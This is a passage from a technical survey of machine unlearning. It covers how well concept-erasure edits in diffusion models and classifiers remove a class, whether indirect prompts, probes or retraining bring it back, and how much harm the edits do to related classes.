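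$$L_{\text{WGA}}=\text{CE}(\text{retain})-\lambda\,\text{CE}_w(\text{forget}),\qquad L_{\text{WDR}}=\text{CE}(\text{retain})-\lambda\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2}$$

CE is the average error in predicting the next word or part of a word, $n$ is the number of weights, and the subscript $w$ means that words the model predicts confidently count for more. The third method, representation misdirection (RMU), steers activations for biology text in random directions and holds those for other text in place.

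Stronger edits cause more forgetting but also more damage, so a fair comparison needs equal forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method at four to six settings, five times each, and compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4. This rise means that the probability a model typically gives the correct next word has fallen by about a third. With WGA and RMU, the error on other subjects rose about four times as much in the model without masking as in the most separated models. With WDR, it rose 1.3 times as much, and the error bars overlapped.

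The size of the effect depends on the method. WDR may gain less from separation because its damage comes from moving all the weights, including those unrelated to biology. For RMU, the fourfold difference is between two very small numbers, since the method hardly harmed other subjects in any model. The model with 20% masking is also an exception to the pattern, because under RMU it did about as well as the most separated models.

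In this experiment, the closest equivalents to neighbouring classes are the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science. The unlearning methods did not use articles on these subjects, so nothing protected them directly. Under WGA, the separated models still lost only about a quarter as much on them. Under WDR the averages were in the expected order but close together, and under RMU there was no clear order.

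### What else the masking changed

All six models learned from the same articles and went through the same unlearning, so the difference in damage must come from how they were trained. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation over ten targets. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't change entanglement without also changing other things.

The most obvious other change is that masking pushes biology into a small group of weights. An edit may do less harm because it has fewer weights to change, rather than because biology overlaps less with other subjects. A model could keep biology in a few weights whose output still looks much like that of the rest, or spread it over many weights and still keep it distinct. Separating the effects of location and overlap would require training models that have one property without the other.

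Masked training also runs a tenth of the other articles through the network with the biology group switched off, so the model learns to handle history or geography without it. If unlearning mostly disrupts that group, this training alone would largely preserve performance on the other subjects, however similar the activations were.

The models may also have known different amounts of biology at the start. A model that can store biology only in a small group of weights probably learns it less well, so a rise of 0.4 in its error means it lost a larger share of what it knew. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, which makes the numbers comparable but doesn't remove this difference. The masking also separated the related subjects from the remaining ones, though three to four times less than it did biology, perhaps because articles on medicine contain a lot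 of biology.

Each masking level has only one trained model, and the five repetitions varied only the unlearning. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the odd result at 20% would recur with a newly trained model.

A factor of four may not carry over to horses and donkeys, because biology and medieval history have little in common beyond language, while horses and donkeys share most of their bodies. The mechanism could still work in an image generator, without the model having to learn legs twice. When a masked model trains on biology text, it can use what its other weights have learned, but it stores what is new in the biology group. It learns to handle other subjects without that group. In an image generator trained this way, horses could depend on leg features learned from donkeys, but donkeys would depend much less on anything learned from horses. Removing horses would then do little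 damage to the model's images of donkeys and would leave those leg features in place.

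## Can the model still produce the class when asked indirectly?

An edited model that no longer draws a horse when prompted with "horse" but still draws good donkeys has kept its features for legs, coats and fields. Someone who wants a horse can try to activate those features indirectly, for example by describing the surroundings, naming a particular kind of horse or adding an adjective. If any of these prompts produces a horse, the edit has suppressed the class without removing it.

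### Context without the name

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned photographs, and most photographs of a jockey at work also show a horse. The network therefore learned to draw horses from the word "jockey" too, and an edit aimed at the word "horse" may not change that. The text encoder adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues plotted the CLIP embeddings of prompts that named horses and of prompts that only used words such as "jockey" and "saddle", and the two groups lay close together.

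To measure this leakage, they searched the captions of LAION, a large collection of pictures from the web, for each target and listed the words that typically accompany it. For castles, these included "moat", "turret" and "drawbridge". They built prompts from these words, without the target's name or its variants, and generated 100 to 235 pictures per target. The indirect recovery rate is the share of these pictures that CLIP labels as the target.

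The unedited model drew the unnamed target in 58.7% of the pictures. SEOT lowered the rate to 24.5% and kept 85% of the model's accuracy on neighbouring classes. SAeUron lowered it to 27.6% and kept 59% of that accuracy. STEREO lowered it to 3.5% but kept only 18% of the accuracy, while SLD lowered it to 0.5% and kept 59%.

The rates vary widely between targets, even before any edit:

| Target | Unedited | ESD | AdvUnlearn | SEOT | SAeUron | STEREO |
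|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 27.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| Bear | 85.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Horse | 75.5 | 33.5 | 23.0 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 7.5 |
| Cat | 96.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 7.0 |
| Castle | 9.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 | – | 0.0 |

SEOT's 6.5% rate for castles is weak evidence that it worked, because the unedited model drew castles only 9.5% of the time. SEOT did not reduce the rate for dogs. SAeUron's average excludes castles, and SEOT's average over the four animals alone is 29.0%, so SAeUron still produces these targets slightly less often than SEOT does.

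Some of the leakage is due to weak erasure. After ESD's edit for cats, 34% of direct requests still produced a cat, so it is not surprising that 38% of indirect requests did too. AdvUnlearn's edit for horses more clearly depends on the word "horse". Only 2.5% of direct requests produced a horse, but 23% of indirect ones did. In the unedited model, direct requests produced a horse more often than indirect ones.

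SLD probably leaks so little because it steers away from horses whatever the prompt mentions, even in a racetrack scene. Wang and colleagues ran it at its strongest preset. SLD kept about as much accuracy on neighbouring classes as SAeUron did and leaked far less, so lower leakage doesn't always mean lower accuracy on those classes.

UCE's average of 10.5% is also misleading because nearly all the leakage must have come from one of the five targets, at a rate of about 52%. Otherwise, the standard deviation over the targets could not be as high as 23.4 points.

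The classifier may overestimate leakage for some targets. CLIP's labels include "horse" and "pony" but not "jockey" or "saddle", so if an edited model drew a jockey standing alone beside a racetrack, "horse" might well be the closest label. Wang and colleagues checked the classifier only on pictures of the five targets, which would not reveal this mistake. For dogs, the classifier could underestimate leakage, since labradors have their own label.

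Among their five additional targets, butterflies became more common in the indirect test after an edit to remove them, rising from 12.2% to 28.9% with ESD and to 37.3% with EraseDiff. One possible reason is that the unedited model drew recognisable species, which CLIP labelled "monarch butterfly" or "swallowtail", while the edited models drew vaguer butterflies. SalUn had no leakage for four of the five targets, but the share of other requests that it drew correctly also fell sharply, from 36.0% to 0.9% for butterflies. A model that seldom draws what people ask for has little chance to leak. The neighbour score for SalUn's butterfly edit is 73.1, which is hard to reconcile with 0.9%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

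Wang and colleagues use the indirect recovery rate as a proxy for the worst case, but it is an average over prompts, so some prompts must recover the target more often. Generating several pictures also raises the chance of recovering it. If each picture had an independent 24.5% chance of showing the target, a batch of four would include it about two times in three.

### Other words for the same thing

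A prompt can also describe a class without naming it. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banana, which is also "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". It argues that a keyword is a single point in a region of possible descriptions, and that an edit aimed at this point leaves much of the region unchanged. In support, it reports that the model still drew the concept with high probability after noise was added to the embedding of a prompt. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts written by a language model were effective at bringing back erased concepts.

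Amara and colleagues measured the effect of synonyms and paraphrases in EraseBench. When the target was "cat", for example, they also asked for a kitten and a tabby. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the concept, in percent, averaged over ten objects.

| Method | The name itself | Synonyms and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 |
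| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 |

Every method suppressed the class less well when the prompt paraphrased it than when the prompt named it. UCE did the least harm to lookalikes such as tigers, but it also left the most paraphrases working. The other four methods all did about the same harm to lookalikes, yet paraphrases still produced the class between 20% and 50% of the time, depending on the method. Some edits evidently block more ways of asking for the class than others while doing similar harm to lookalikes.

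Amara and colleagues also tried to protect the lookalikes by adding tigers and panthers to the classes the edit should preserve. This improved pictures of the lookalikes, but cats began to reappear as more classes were added. They show this only in sample pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Cats should reappear if they share features with tigers, because training that preserves a tiger's face also preserves most of what the model needs for a cat's. Removing "cat" together with its paraphrases worked better. It suppressed cats more thoroughly than removing the name alone, and pictures of similar concepts had fewer visible flaws.

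Pham and colleagues also try to cover more of the region, by training on many prompts. If $e$ is the name to erase, $a$ a harmless replacement and $k$ a context such as "in a bowl", their version of a redirecting edit reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{edited}}(k+e)-\hat\epsilon_{\text{original}}(k+a)\big\|^2$$

where the plus sign means putting the words into one prompt. "A banana in a bowl" might then give the same noise prediction as "an apple in a bowl". The context appears on both sides, so the edit has no reason to change the bowl. For edits to the cross-attention matrices, whole prompts caused severe forgetting because the edit also suppressed the context. There they blend the contexts' embeddings into the tokens of the name only. They report stronger erasure and better retention when they add these changes to existing methods. However, the training prompts still contain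 the name, so any effect on "a yellow fruit that monkeys love" depends on how well the edit generalises.

### Subclasses and adjectives

Saha and colleagues also used their SEE benchmark to test class hierarchies, sorting its objects into 11 superclasses such as vehicles, food and furniture. After removing a superclass with one of six methods, they prompted the model for its members, such as "car" and "red car" after removing "vehicle". They generated four pictures for each of the benchmark's 5,056 prompts and checked whether each picture contained a member of the superclass.

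With every method, about 80% to 100% of the pictures still showed the removed superclass for eight of the eleven superclasses. Removing "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars and buses. The unedited model drew a vehicle in 95.7% of these pictures, and the edited models did so in 91.6% to 95.4%.

This makes sense for edits that target a word. People caption a photograph "car" or "bus" far more often than "vehicle", so the model can learn to draw cars without relying on the word "vehicle". If the embeddings of "car" and "vehicle" aren't close enough, a closed-form edit to "vehicle" leaves cars intact for the same reason it leaves unrelated objects intact.

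The three other superclasses were accessories, kitchen items and indoor objects, with rates between 57% and 82%. "Kitchen" and "indoor" are names for places, so removing them may have changed the surroundings more than it changed the forks and clocks. A fork on a bare background is harder to recognise as a kitchen item, so part of the drop may come from losing a shared setting.

Adding an adjective to the prompt brings back an erased class less often than naming a subclass does. When Saha and colleagues removed a single object, such as "car", and prompted for it with and without attributes, it appeared in roughly 23% to 35% of the images, depending on the method, compared with about 92% before the edit. RECE had the lowest rate and SPM the highest. The methods better suppressed prompts that were closer to the original wording. In one example, all the edited models shown failed to draw "a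 bird" but could still draw "a red bird". The vectors for "red bird" differ from those for "bird" alone, so an edit fitted to the shorter prompt may miss them.

The results behind this average vary widely between objects. After RECE's edits, cars still appeared in 68% of the pictures and teddy bears in 73%, compared with 13% for forks. Saha and colleagues describe forks as easy to erase, but the classifier recognised a fork in only 37% of the unedited model's pictures. Relative to the unedited model, RECE left about a third of the forks and about 70% of the cars, a smaller gap than in the raw figures.

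Cross-attention maps hint at how an edited model can still draw an object that the edit was supposed to remove. When the unedited model draws a couch, the influence of the word "couch" is concentrated on that part of the picture. When an edited model still draws a couch, the word's influence is scattered over irrelevant areas. Something other than the normal link between the word and its place in the picture must be helping to produce the couch, perhaps the vectors of the other words or the image layers themselves. Methods with more scattered attention also failed more often.

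Saha and colleagues also removed all 63 variants of an object, from "red couch" to "small red wooden couch". When they did this in a single edit, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Removing the variants one after another worked much better. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, though RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

For closed-form edits, the mathematics suggests a reason. Suppose all $n$ variants had the same embedding, and let $c$ be the combined resistance from the words to preserve and the penalty on changing the matrix. The share of the original response that remains is

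$$\text{in a single edit: }\frac{c}{c+n},\qquad\text{one after another: }\left(\frac{c}{c+1}\right)^n$$

With $c=10$ and $n=63$, a single edit leaves 14% and successive edits leave 0.2%. The formula assumes that each new edit starts from the latest weights, so the resistance never builds up against the total change. For the same reason, neighbouring words drift about 16% more in this example than they do with a single edit. Real variants differ from one another, and methods that train the weights may benefit just from more training. A full comparison of single and successive edits would have to count the damage to other objects as well as the surviving couches.

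### Should removing "vehicle" remove cars?

A model meant to unlearn horses has undisputedly failed if it still generates a jockey riding one. Researchers disagree about whether generating a subclass also counts as failure, and each benchmark uses a different rule.

| Source | Removed | Should disappear too | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | vehicle | car, bus, red car | traffic light, chair |
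| Amara and colleagues | cat | kitten, tabby | tiger, cheetah |
| Wang and colleagues | cat | – | kitten, lynx, tiger |
| Wang and colleagues | car | – | sedan, hatchback, van |

Whether unlearning a class should also remove its subtypes can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Wang and colleagues removed "car", the model kept 74% of its accuracy on sedans, vans and other kinds of car with ESD, and 16% with STEREO. ESD does better under their rule, which favors keeping the subtypes, while STEREO does better under Saha and colleagues' rule, which favors removing them.

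Saha and colleagues' rule seems right for anyone who wants the pictures gone, since a car is a vehicle in ordinary English. But they gave the methods only the word "vehicle", and the methods did more or less what their formulas imply. The results show that a general word is a poor way to specify a class, but leave open whether the methods could remove vehicles given a list of cars, buses, trucks and so on. The experiment with 63 couches suggests that a list would help, though it also matters how the edit processes the list.

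An edit's effect on the target and on other classes also depends on the replacement it uses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, kept the method and settings fixed for ten targets and changed only the replacement. Replacements that overlapped with the target suppressed it least, while unrelated ones suppressed it more but did the most damage to other classes. The best compromise on average was a sibling, meaning a class of the same general kind that does not overlap with the target, such as cat for dog. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that a closely related replacement preserved other classes best.

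General words may also be harder to suppress in the first place. Zhang and colleagues copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much the target faded. If $p_u$ is layer $u$'s share of the total effect and there are $N$ layers, the spread is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_u p_u\log p_u\Big)$$

This measure equals 1 if every layer contributes equally and $1/N$ if only one layer contributes. "Dog" was spread more evenly across layers than "corgi", and how well the edit suppressed "dog" depended more on the choice of replacement. Across a hundred objects, a more even spread was also associated with greater dependence on the replacement. This is a correlation, but it is plausible because "dog" covers animals that look very different from one another.

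Some developers want to remove the members and keep the general class. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, remove jays, macaws and bald eagles while trying to preserve "bird". They found that removing many members wears down the general class, because each edit also suppresses features that all the members need. In their example, a model that had lost many celebrities became visibly worse at drawing a person. Their method adds a product of two small matrices, $AB$, to a layer's weights:

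$$W'=W+AB$$

They set $B$ to ignore the directions that represent "bird" and train only $A$. $B$ outputs zero for any input made up entirely of those directions, so the edit can't change the layer's response to it.

This protects the general word, but it also creates another indirect route to the erased class. Every bird in a picture belongs to some species, so a model that draws birds well may draw a jay when the prompt says only "a bird". A test of this kind of edit should therefore count how many pictures generated from that prompt show jays.

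## Is the class still encoded inside the model?

A model may still hold everything it needs to draw a horse even when an indirect prompt fails to produce one. Anyone who has the weights can test this more directly by checking whether the model's activations still distinguish horses from other classes, or by training the model briefly on a few horse pictures and measuring how soon it draws horses again.

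Shared features complicate both tests, because a model retrained without horses would probably also distinguish them from donkeys and learn them quickly. Only comparing the edited model with this retrained one can show whether anything specific to horses survived the edit, and few experiments make that comparison.

### Reading the class from a classifier

The best comparisons come from image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. To apply a linear probe, an experimenter replaces the last layer, which computes the class scores, and trains the new one on pictures of every class while the other layers stay frozen. The experimenter then measures how often the probe recognises the forget class.

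In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) probed classifiers after several kinds of edit. The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten classes. SCRUB trains the model to imitate the original on the retain classes and diverge from it on the forget class. UNSIR disrupts the forget class with specially designed noise, then restores performance on the other classes.

| Model | Own output, 1 class of CIFAR-10 | Probe, 1 class of CIFAR-10 | Probe, 1 class of CIFAR-100 | Probe, 10 classes of CIFAR-100 |
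|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain loss | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

The probes recover most of the lost accuracy, but they also do so on a reference model retrained without the class, so only accuracy above that reference is evidence that class-specific information survives. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random labels exceed the reference by about 15 points, while SCRUB and gradient ascent fall below it. On CIFAR-100, no edited model in the table exceeds the reference when one class is forgotten, but all of them do when ten are. The ten classes formed two groups of related classes, so retraining without them also removed each class's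 closest relatives. This probably left the reference with fewer useful features, although the probe's task also changes when it has to tell ten forgotten classes apart.

Gao and colleagues explain how accuracy can fall to zero while the features stay readable. Late in training, a classifier's features for class $k$ cluster around their mean $\mu_k$, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards the same mean. If the features don't move during the edit, gradient ascent on class $k$ ends with

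$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k\quad(i\neq k)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The weights for the forget class now point directly away from its pictures, so the classifier never chooses it. The proof assumes fixed features, but the edited networks showed much the same pattern. When Gao and colleagues restricted SalUn to the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the others was 93.4%, compared with 93.2% when SalUn edited the whole network. The usual scores can't tell these two edits apart, even though one of them leaves every feature exactly as it was.

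Their remedy sets each class's weights equal to the mean of its features and updates them during the edit. This keeps the weights aligned with the class's features, so the edit has to change the features themselves. With UNSIR, the remedy lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 31.2% and left accuracy on the other classes at about 92%, but the classifier's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.5% to 12.9%. With SalUn, the remedy mostly prevented forgetting, and the classifier still recognised the class 78.1% of the time. UNSIR was the only method that beat the retrained reference in all six of their tests.

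The probe accuracy of 31.2% is far below the 77.4% that features learned from the nine retain classes would allow. The edit therefore suppressed features that a model can learn from the retain classes alone, at least for pictures of the forget class. Accuracy on the retain classes fell by only about two points, so it evidently didn't depend on these features responding to forget-class pictures as they had before the edit.

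In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) estimate how much information about the forgotten classes remains in the later layers, on a scale where the original model scores 1 and the retrained model 0. After removing 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, seven earlier methods that kept the classifier usable scored between 0.40 and 0.87. This is the strongest evidence from classifiers that edits leave behind more than shared features. Their own method, which moves the features of forgotten pictures towards those of retained pictures at several depths, scored 0.05, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

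Unlearning can change a model's features substantially and still leave information about the class in them. On a similarity measure where the original model scores 100, SCRUB's features dropped to 53, yet its score for remaining information was 0.70. The model retrained without a tenth of the classes scored 86 for similarity, so leaving those classes out changes the features rather little. The method from *Erase at the Core* scored 39, a much larger change than retraining made.

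### Finishing a half-drawn picture

A diffusion model has no last layer with a set of weights for each class, so the explanation from classifiers doesn't carry over directly. The closest counterpart to that layer is the connection between the prompt and the image layers. An edit can break this connection and leave the layers that generate horses untouched. An experimenter can test those layers by giving the model part of a picture instead of relying on a prompt.

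Lu and colleagues had the unedited Stable Diffusion draw an object for the first ten of fifty steps, then had an edited model finish the picture. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 62% of the pictures when the model had been edited with UCE, 37% to 55% with two versions of ESD, 21% with STEREO and 3% with gradient ascent, compared with 78% for the unedited model. STEREO had looked much more thorough when they searched for prompts that would bring the concept back, which it did in about 6% of pictures or fewer.

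Gradient ascent evidently harmed the target much more than unrelated concepts, so general damage doesn't explain its result. Its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. Equal damage to everything would therefore have left about 43% of the completed pictures recognisable. The test has no separate score for close neighbours, though, and no reference model retrained without the target class. Such a reference matters because a half-drawn horse already has the outline of a horse after ten steps, and a model that knew only donkeys might fill in the legs and coat well enough for a classifier to accept it.

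In another test, Lu and colleagues gave the model no picture. They added extra noise after each denoising step, ran the model several times, and kept the picture that best matched the concept. The class reappeared in 22% of cases after UCE and 28% after the version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention. Choosing the best of several pictures raises the rate even if the noise has no effect. UCE's ordinary rate was 4.4%, so seven tries, one for each noise level, would produce the class 27% of the time by luck alone. ESD's ordinary rate was 1%, which would give only 7%, so the extra noise probably did bring the class back in some cases after ESD.

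Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, tested newer models with a procedure that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original model generates an image of the erased object, the experimenter adds noise up to 60% of the maximum timestep, and the edited model removes the noise with a blank prompt. A classifier then gives its confidence that the result shows the object. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, models edited with methods that blocked adversarial prompts for golf balls still regenerated golf balls. This is almost inevitable for edits that change only the response to particular words, since a blank prompt contains none of them.

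The table shows their results for erasing several everyday objects at once. AVCE is Deng and colleagues' own method.

| Method | SDXL: objects still drawn on request | SDXL: audit confidence | FLUX: objects still drawn on request | FLUX: audit confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 87.2% | – | 89.5% | – |
| ESD | 77.8% | 0.85 | 86.2% | 0.76 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 0.74 | 79.8% | 0.68 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 0.69 | 80.5% | 0.67 |
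| STEREO | 72.2% | 0.62 | 82.4% | 0.63 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 0.18 | 16.3% | 0.29 |

On these two models, most ordinary requests still produced the objects after the earlier methods were applied, so there was little left for an audit to uncover. UCE and RECE did stop the objects from appearing on SDXL, but only by ruining the model. The golf ball test on the older model is better evidence of hidden knowledge, since suppression had worked there. As the number of erased concepts rose from five to twenty, the earlier methods did worse both in the audit and on ordinary requests, so the audit trend partly reflects failed suppression. AVCE deteriorated much more slowly.

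The audit has no score for the unedited model or for one trained without the objects, so it is unclear what confidence to expect after a successful removal. Deng and colleagues also report a score based on similarity to the original picture, but they count high similarity as a sign of removal, which contradicts their description of the test.

AVCE searches for text embeddings that still produce the object and edits the cross-attention matrices against them. It also edits the self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the picture and receive no text. If $\Sigma$ describes the directions active where the object appears, the new key and value matrices are

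$$W'=W(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

with $\kappa$ setting the strength. Further training then weakens what remains. The formula shrinks every direction that is active on a horse, including those for its legs, and doesn't compare them with the directions donkeys use. Deng and colleagues checked the rest of the model with general captions, on which SDXL's FID rose from 11.9 to 14.9, about as much as with other methods. They did not score close neighbours, so AVCE's good audit results could partly come from removing shared features. They also built the method around this audit and did not test whether retraining brings the objects back.

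Audits can also seem to find a class that the model does not encode. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would make an edited model redraw a given picture with a blank prompt. Without constraints, the search succeeded even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. They therefore penalised paths from noise to picture that a working diffusion model would not follow, and still recovered concepts from models edited with existing methods. Ruling out a random network is a useful check, but a network trained on everything except the concept would be a stricter one.

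### How fast the class comes back

Mandal and Gottwald compared relearning with such a reference. They trained each edited model on 20 pictures of the forget class for 50 updates and did the same with a model that had learned only from the retain classes. If $p^{(t)}$ is the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigns to the forget class after $t$ updates, their score is

$$\Delta=\frac{|p^{(50)}_{\text{edited}}-p^{(0)}_{\text{edited}}|}{|p^{(50)}_{\text{retrained}}-p^{(0)}_{\text{retrained}}|}$$

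A score of 1 means that the unlearned model relearned the class as fast as the reference model first learned it. The class was the digit 1 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and male faces in CelebA. The comparisons include the feature unlearning method of Moon and colleagues (2024).

| Edit | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | – |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.315 | – |
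| Moon and colleagues' method | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Surgery on the retain gradient | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Retrained reference | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On CelebA, every edited model recovered more than the reference did. Features learned from female faces can't explain the difference, because the reference had those too, so something about male faces probably survived. On MNIST the edited models recovered less than a third as much as the reference. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that the edits really removed the digit.

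But missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model would relearn the digit more slowly than one that never knew it. Something about the edited weights must make the digit harder to learn, at least over 50 updates. Gradient ascent has a perfect score of 0.000, but its model could no longer draw recognisable digits of any kind. UNO's model still drew the other digits well, so its low score must have another cause, which the experiment doesn't identify.

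Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated pictures. If the reference gained 20 percentage points on CelebA, chance could easily shift that gain by three or four points. All four CelebA scores are divided by this gain, so measuring it that much too low would raise them all by about a fifth. The excess is larger than that, but the experiment needs repeating. For ImageNet, retraining a reference would have taken too much compute.

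Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the whole course of relearning. They add up how far the error on the forget class is above its minimum at each of $K$ retraining steps:

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t,D_f)-\Phi_{\min}\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error and $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps. The sum starts with the edited model's current error, so a badly damaged model can score well before it has relearned anything. In the classifier tests, SalUn had a long delay but poor accuracy on the retained classes. With 30% of the classes removed, the SalUn model correctly classified 57% of the retained training pictures, compared with 93% for a retrained model.

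To delay relearning, Tran and Woo combine gradient ascent with a small amount of fresh random weights at every step. This lengthened the delay in classifiers. In Stable Diffusion, adding both parts to ESD and SalUn to remove nudity reduced the unwanted output but shortened the delay by 4% to 5%. The differences are small and there is no retrained model for comparison, but they suggest that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily slow relearning.

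*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested whether edited models could relearn Van Gogh's style. The test trained small add-on matrices on one Van Gogh-style picture at a time for 100 steps, with the edited model's own weights frozen. In the model edited with AdvUnlearn, 72.5% of pictures still lacked the style after relearning, down from 92% before. For ESD, UCE and two other editing methods, only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures still lacked it. People also use add-ons like these to teach models entirely new styles, so the style's quick return is little evidence that it was still encoded, unless it is compared with how quickly a model that never learned Van Gogh picks up the style.

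### Return without pictures of the class

A class can also come back when nobody tries to restore it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased cars, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then trained the model further on pictures of other objects. In a second test, they erased 100 celebrities and trained on pictures of others. The table shows the percentage of requests for the erased class that produced it.

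| Method | Objects: before | Objects: after | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the word "ship" produces ships again after the edited model is trained on pictures of other objects, that is better evidence of surviving knowledge than an ordinary relearning test provides. Those pictures may improve features that ships share with other objects, but they can't teach a model what the word "ship" means, so that information must have remained in the edited weights. A reference model retrained without ships could hardly produce them after the same training.

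In one test, ten celebrities erased with MACE began to return after only 20 steps of further training on 250 pictures. An erased class can also appear without being requested. One model that had been made to forget cars drew one when prompted for an airplane. Erasing more concepts at once made the return worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

A class can stay suppressed through later training and still be fully encoded, so UCE's resistance to that training doesn't mean that it removes more. UCE doesn't change the image layers, and it had the highest score of any edit when Lu and colleagues asked models to finish half-drawn pictures. It also lost most of its effect when the later training used pictures in Van Gogh's style. Ordinary training on other objects may do little to restore the link between the erased word and the image layers.

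Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue that some return is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the directions that encode the erased concept. Their proof uses a diffusion model with a single weight matrix. It shows that further training changes the weights in those directions, but the model also has to change them to recognise noise there. Suppose the new pictures have an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$ along an erased direction. After full training, this model's estimate of the clean picture along that direction is

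$$\hat x_0=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sigma^2}{\bar\alpha_t\sigma^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$$

The feature comes back if the new pictures vary along the direction. Otherwise $\sigma^2$ is zero, which makes the estimate zero, and the feature stays gone. For example, training on donkeys would restore the legs that horses share with them, but nothing that only horses have. The proof therefore explains how shared features return, but not how Stable Diffusion recovered whole ships. A likelier explanation for the ships is that the edits made a shallow change and later training undid it.

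In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated the experiment in ten stages, starting with pictures close in meaning to the erased concept and moving further away. They counted a concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and the concept's CLIP score was close to the original model's. Golf balls returned with the first 50 pictures after an ESD edit outside the cross-attention layers, and at the fourth stage after an ESD edit to the cross-attention layers alone. They did not return after Receler.

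To make erasure last longer, Aladawi and colleagues train the edited model for another 100 steps, with a restriction on each update. They record the activations that a list of similar concepts produces, find the main directions $M$ among them, and remove the part of the gradient that acts on those directions:

$$\nabla_W L\;\leftarrow\;\nabla_W L\,(I-MM^{\top})$$

With the more fragile ESD edit, golf balls returned at the first stage. A list of other sports balls, such as tennis balls and basketballs, delayed their return to the second stage, and a list of things that look like golf balls, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, delayed it to the fourth. Neither list helped with the ESD edit to cross-attention.

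Aladawi and colleagues conclude that visual resemblance matters more than belonging to the same category, because the image layers represent shapes and textures. The comparison covers only one object and one list of each kind, but the result is what one would expect if golf balls return through features they share with other small, smooth, white objects, whether or not those objects are related to sport.

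## Can a method remove only what is particular to the class?

Aladawi and colleagues delayed the return of golf balls by protecting pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls during training. Several other methods are designed mainly to provide this kind of protection. They are meant to remove the features particular to golf balls, for example, and keep those that golf balls share with tennis balls.

### Training on the nearest classes

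Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, state the aim of their method, FADE, as a condition on every prompt $x$:

$$P_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)\to 0,\qquad P_{\text{edited}}(y_c\mid x)\approx P_{\text{original}}(y_c\mid x)\ \text{ for every other concept } c$$

Here $y_c$ is a picture of concept $c$. Taken literally, the two halves of the condition conflict. If "golf ball" almost always produces golf balls and that share falls to zero, other pictures must replace them, but under the second half no other concept may become more common. The condition makes sense only if the second half doesn't apply to requests for the target itself.

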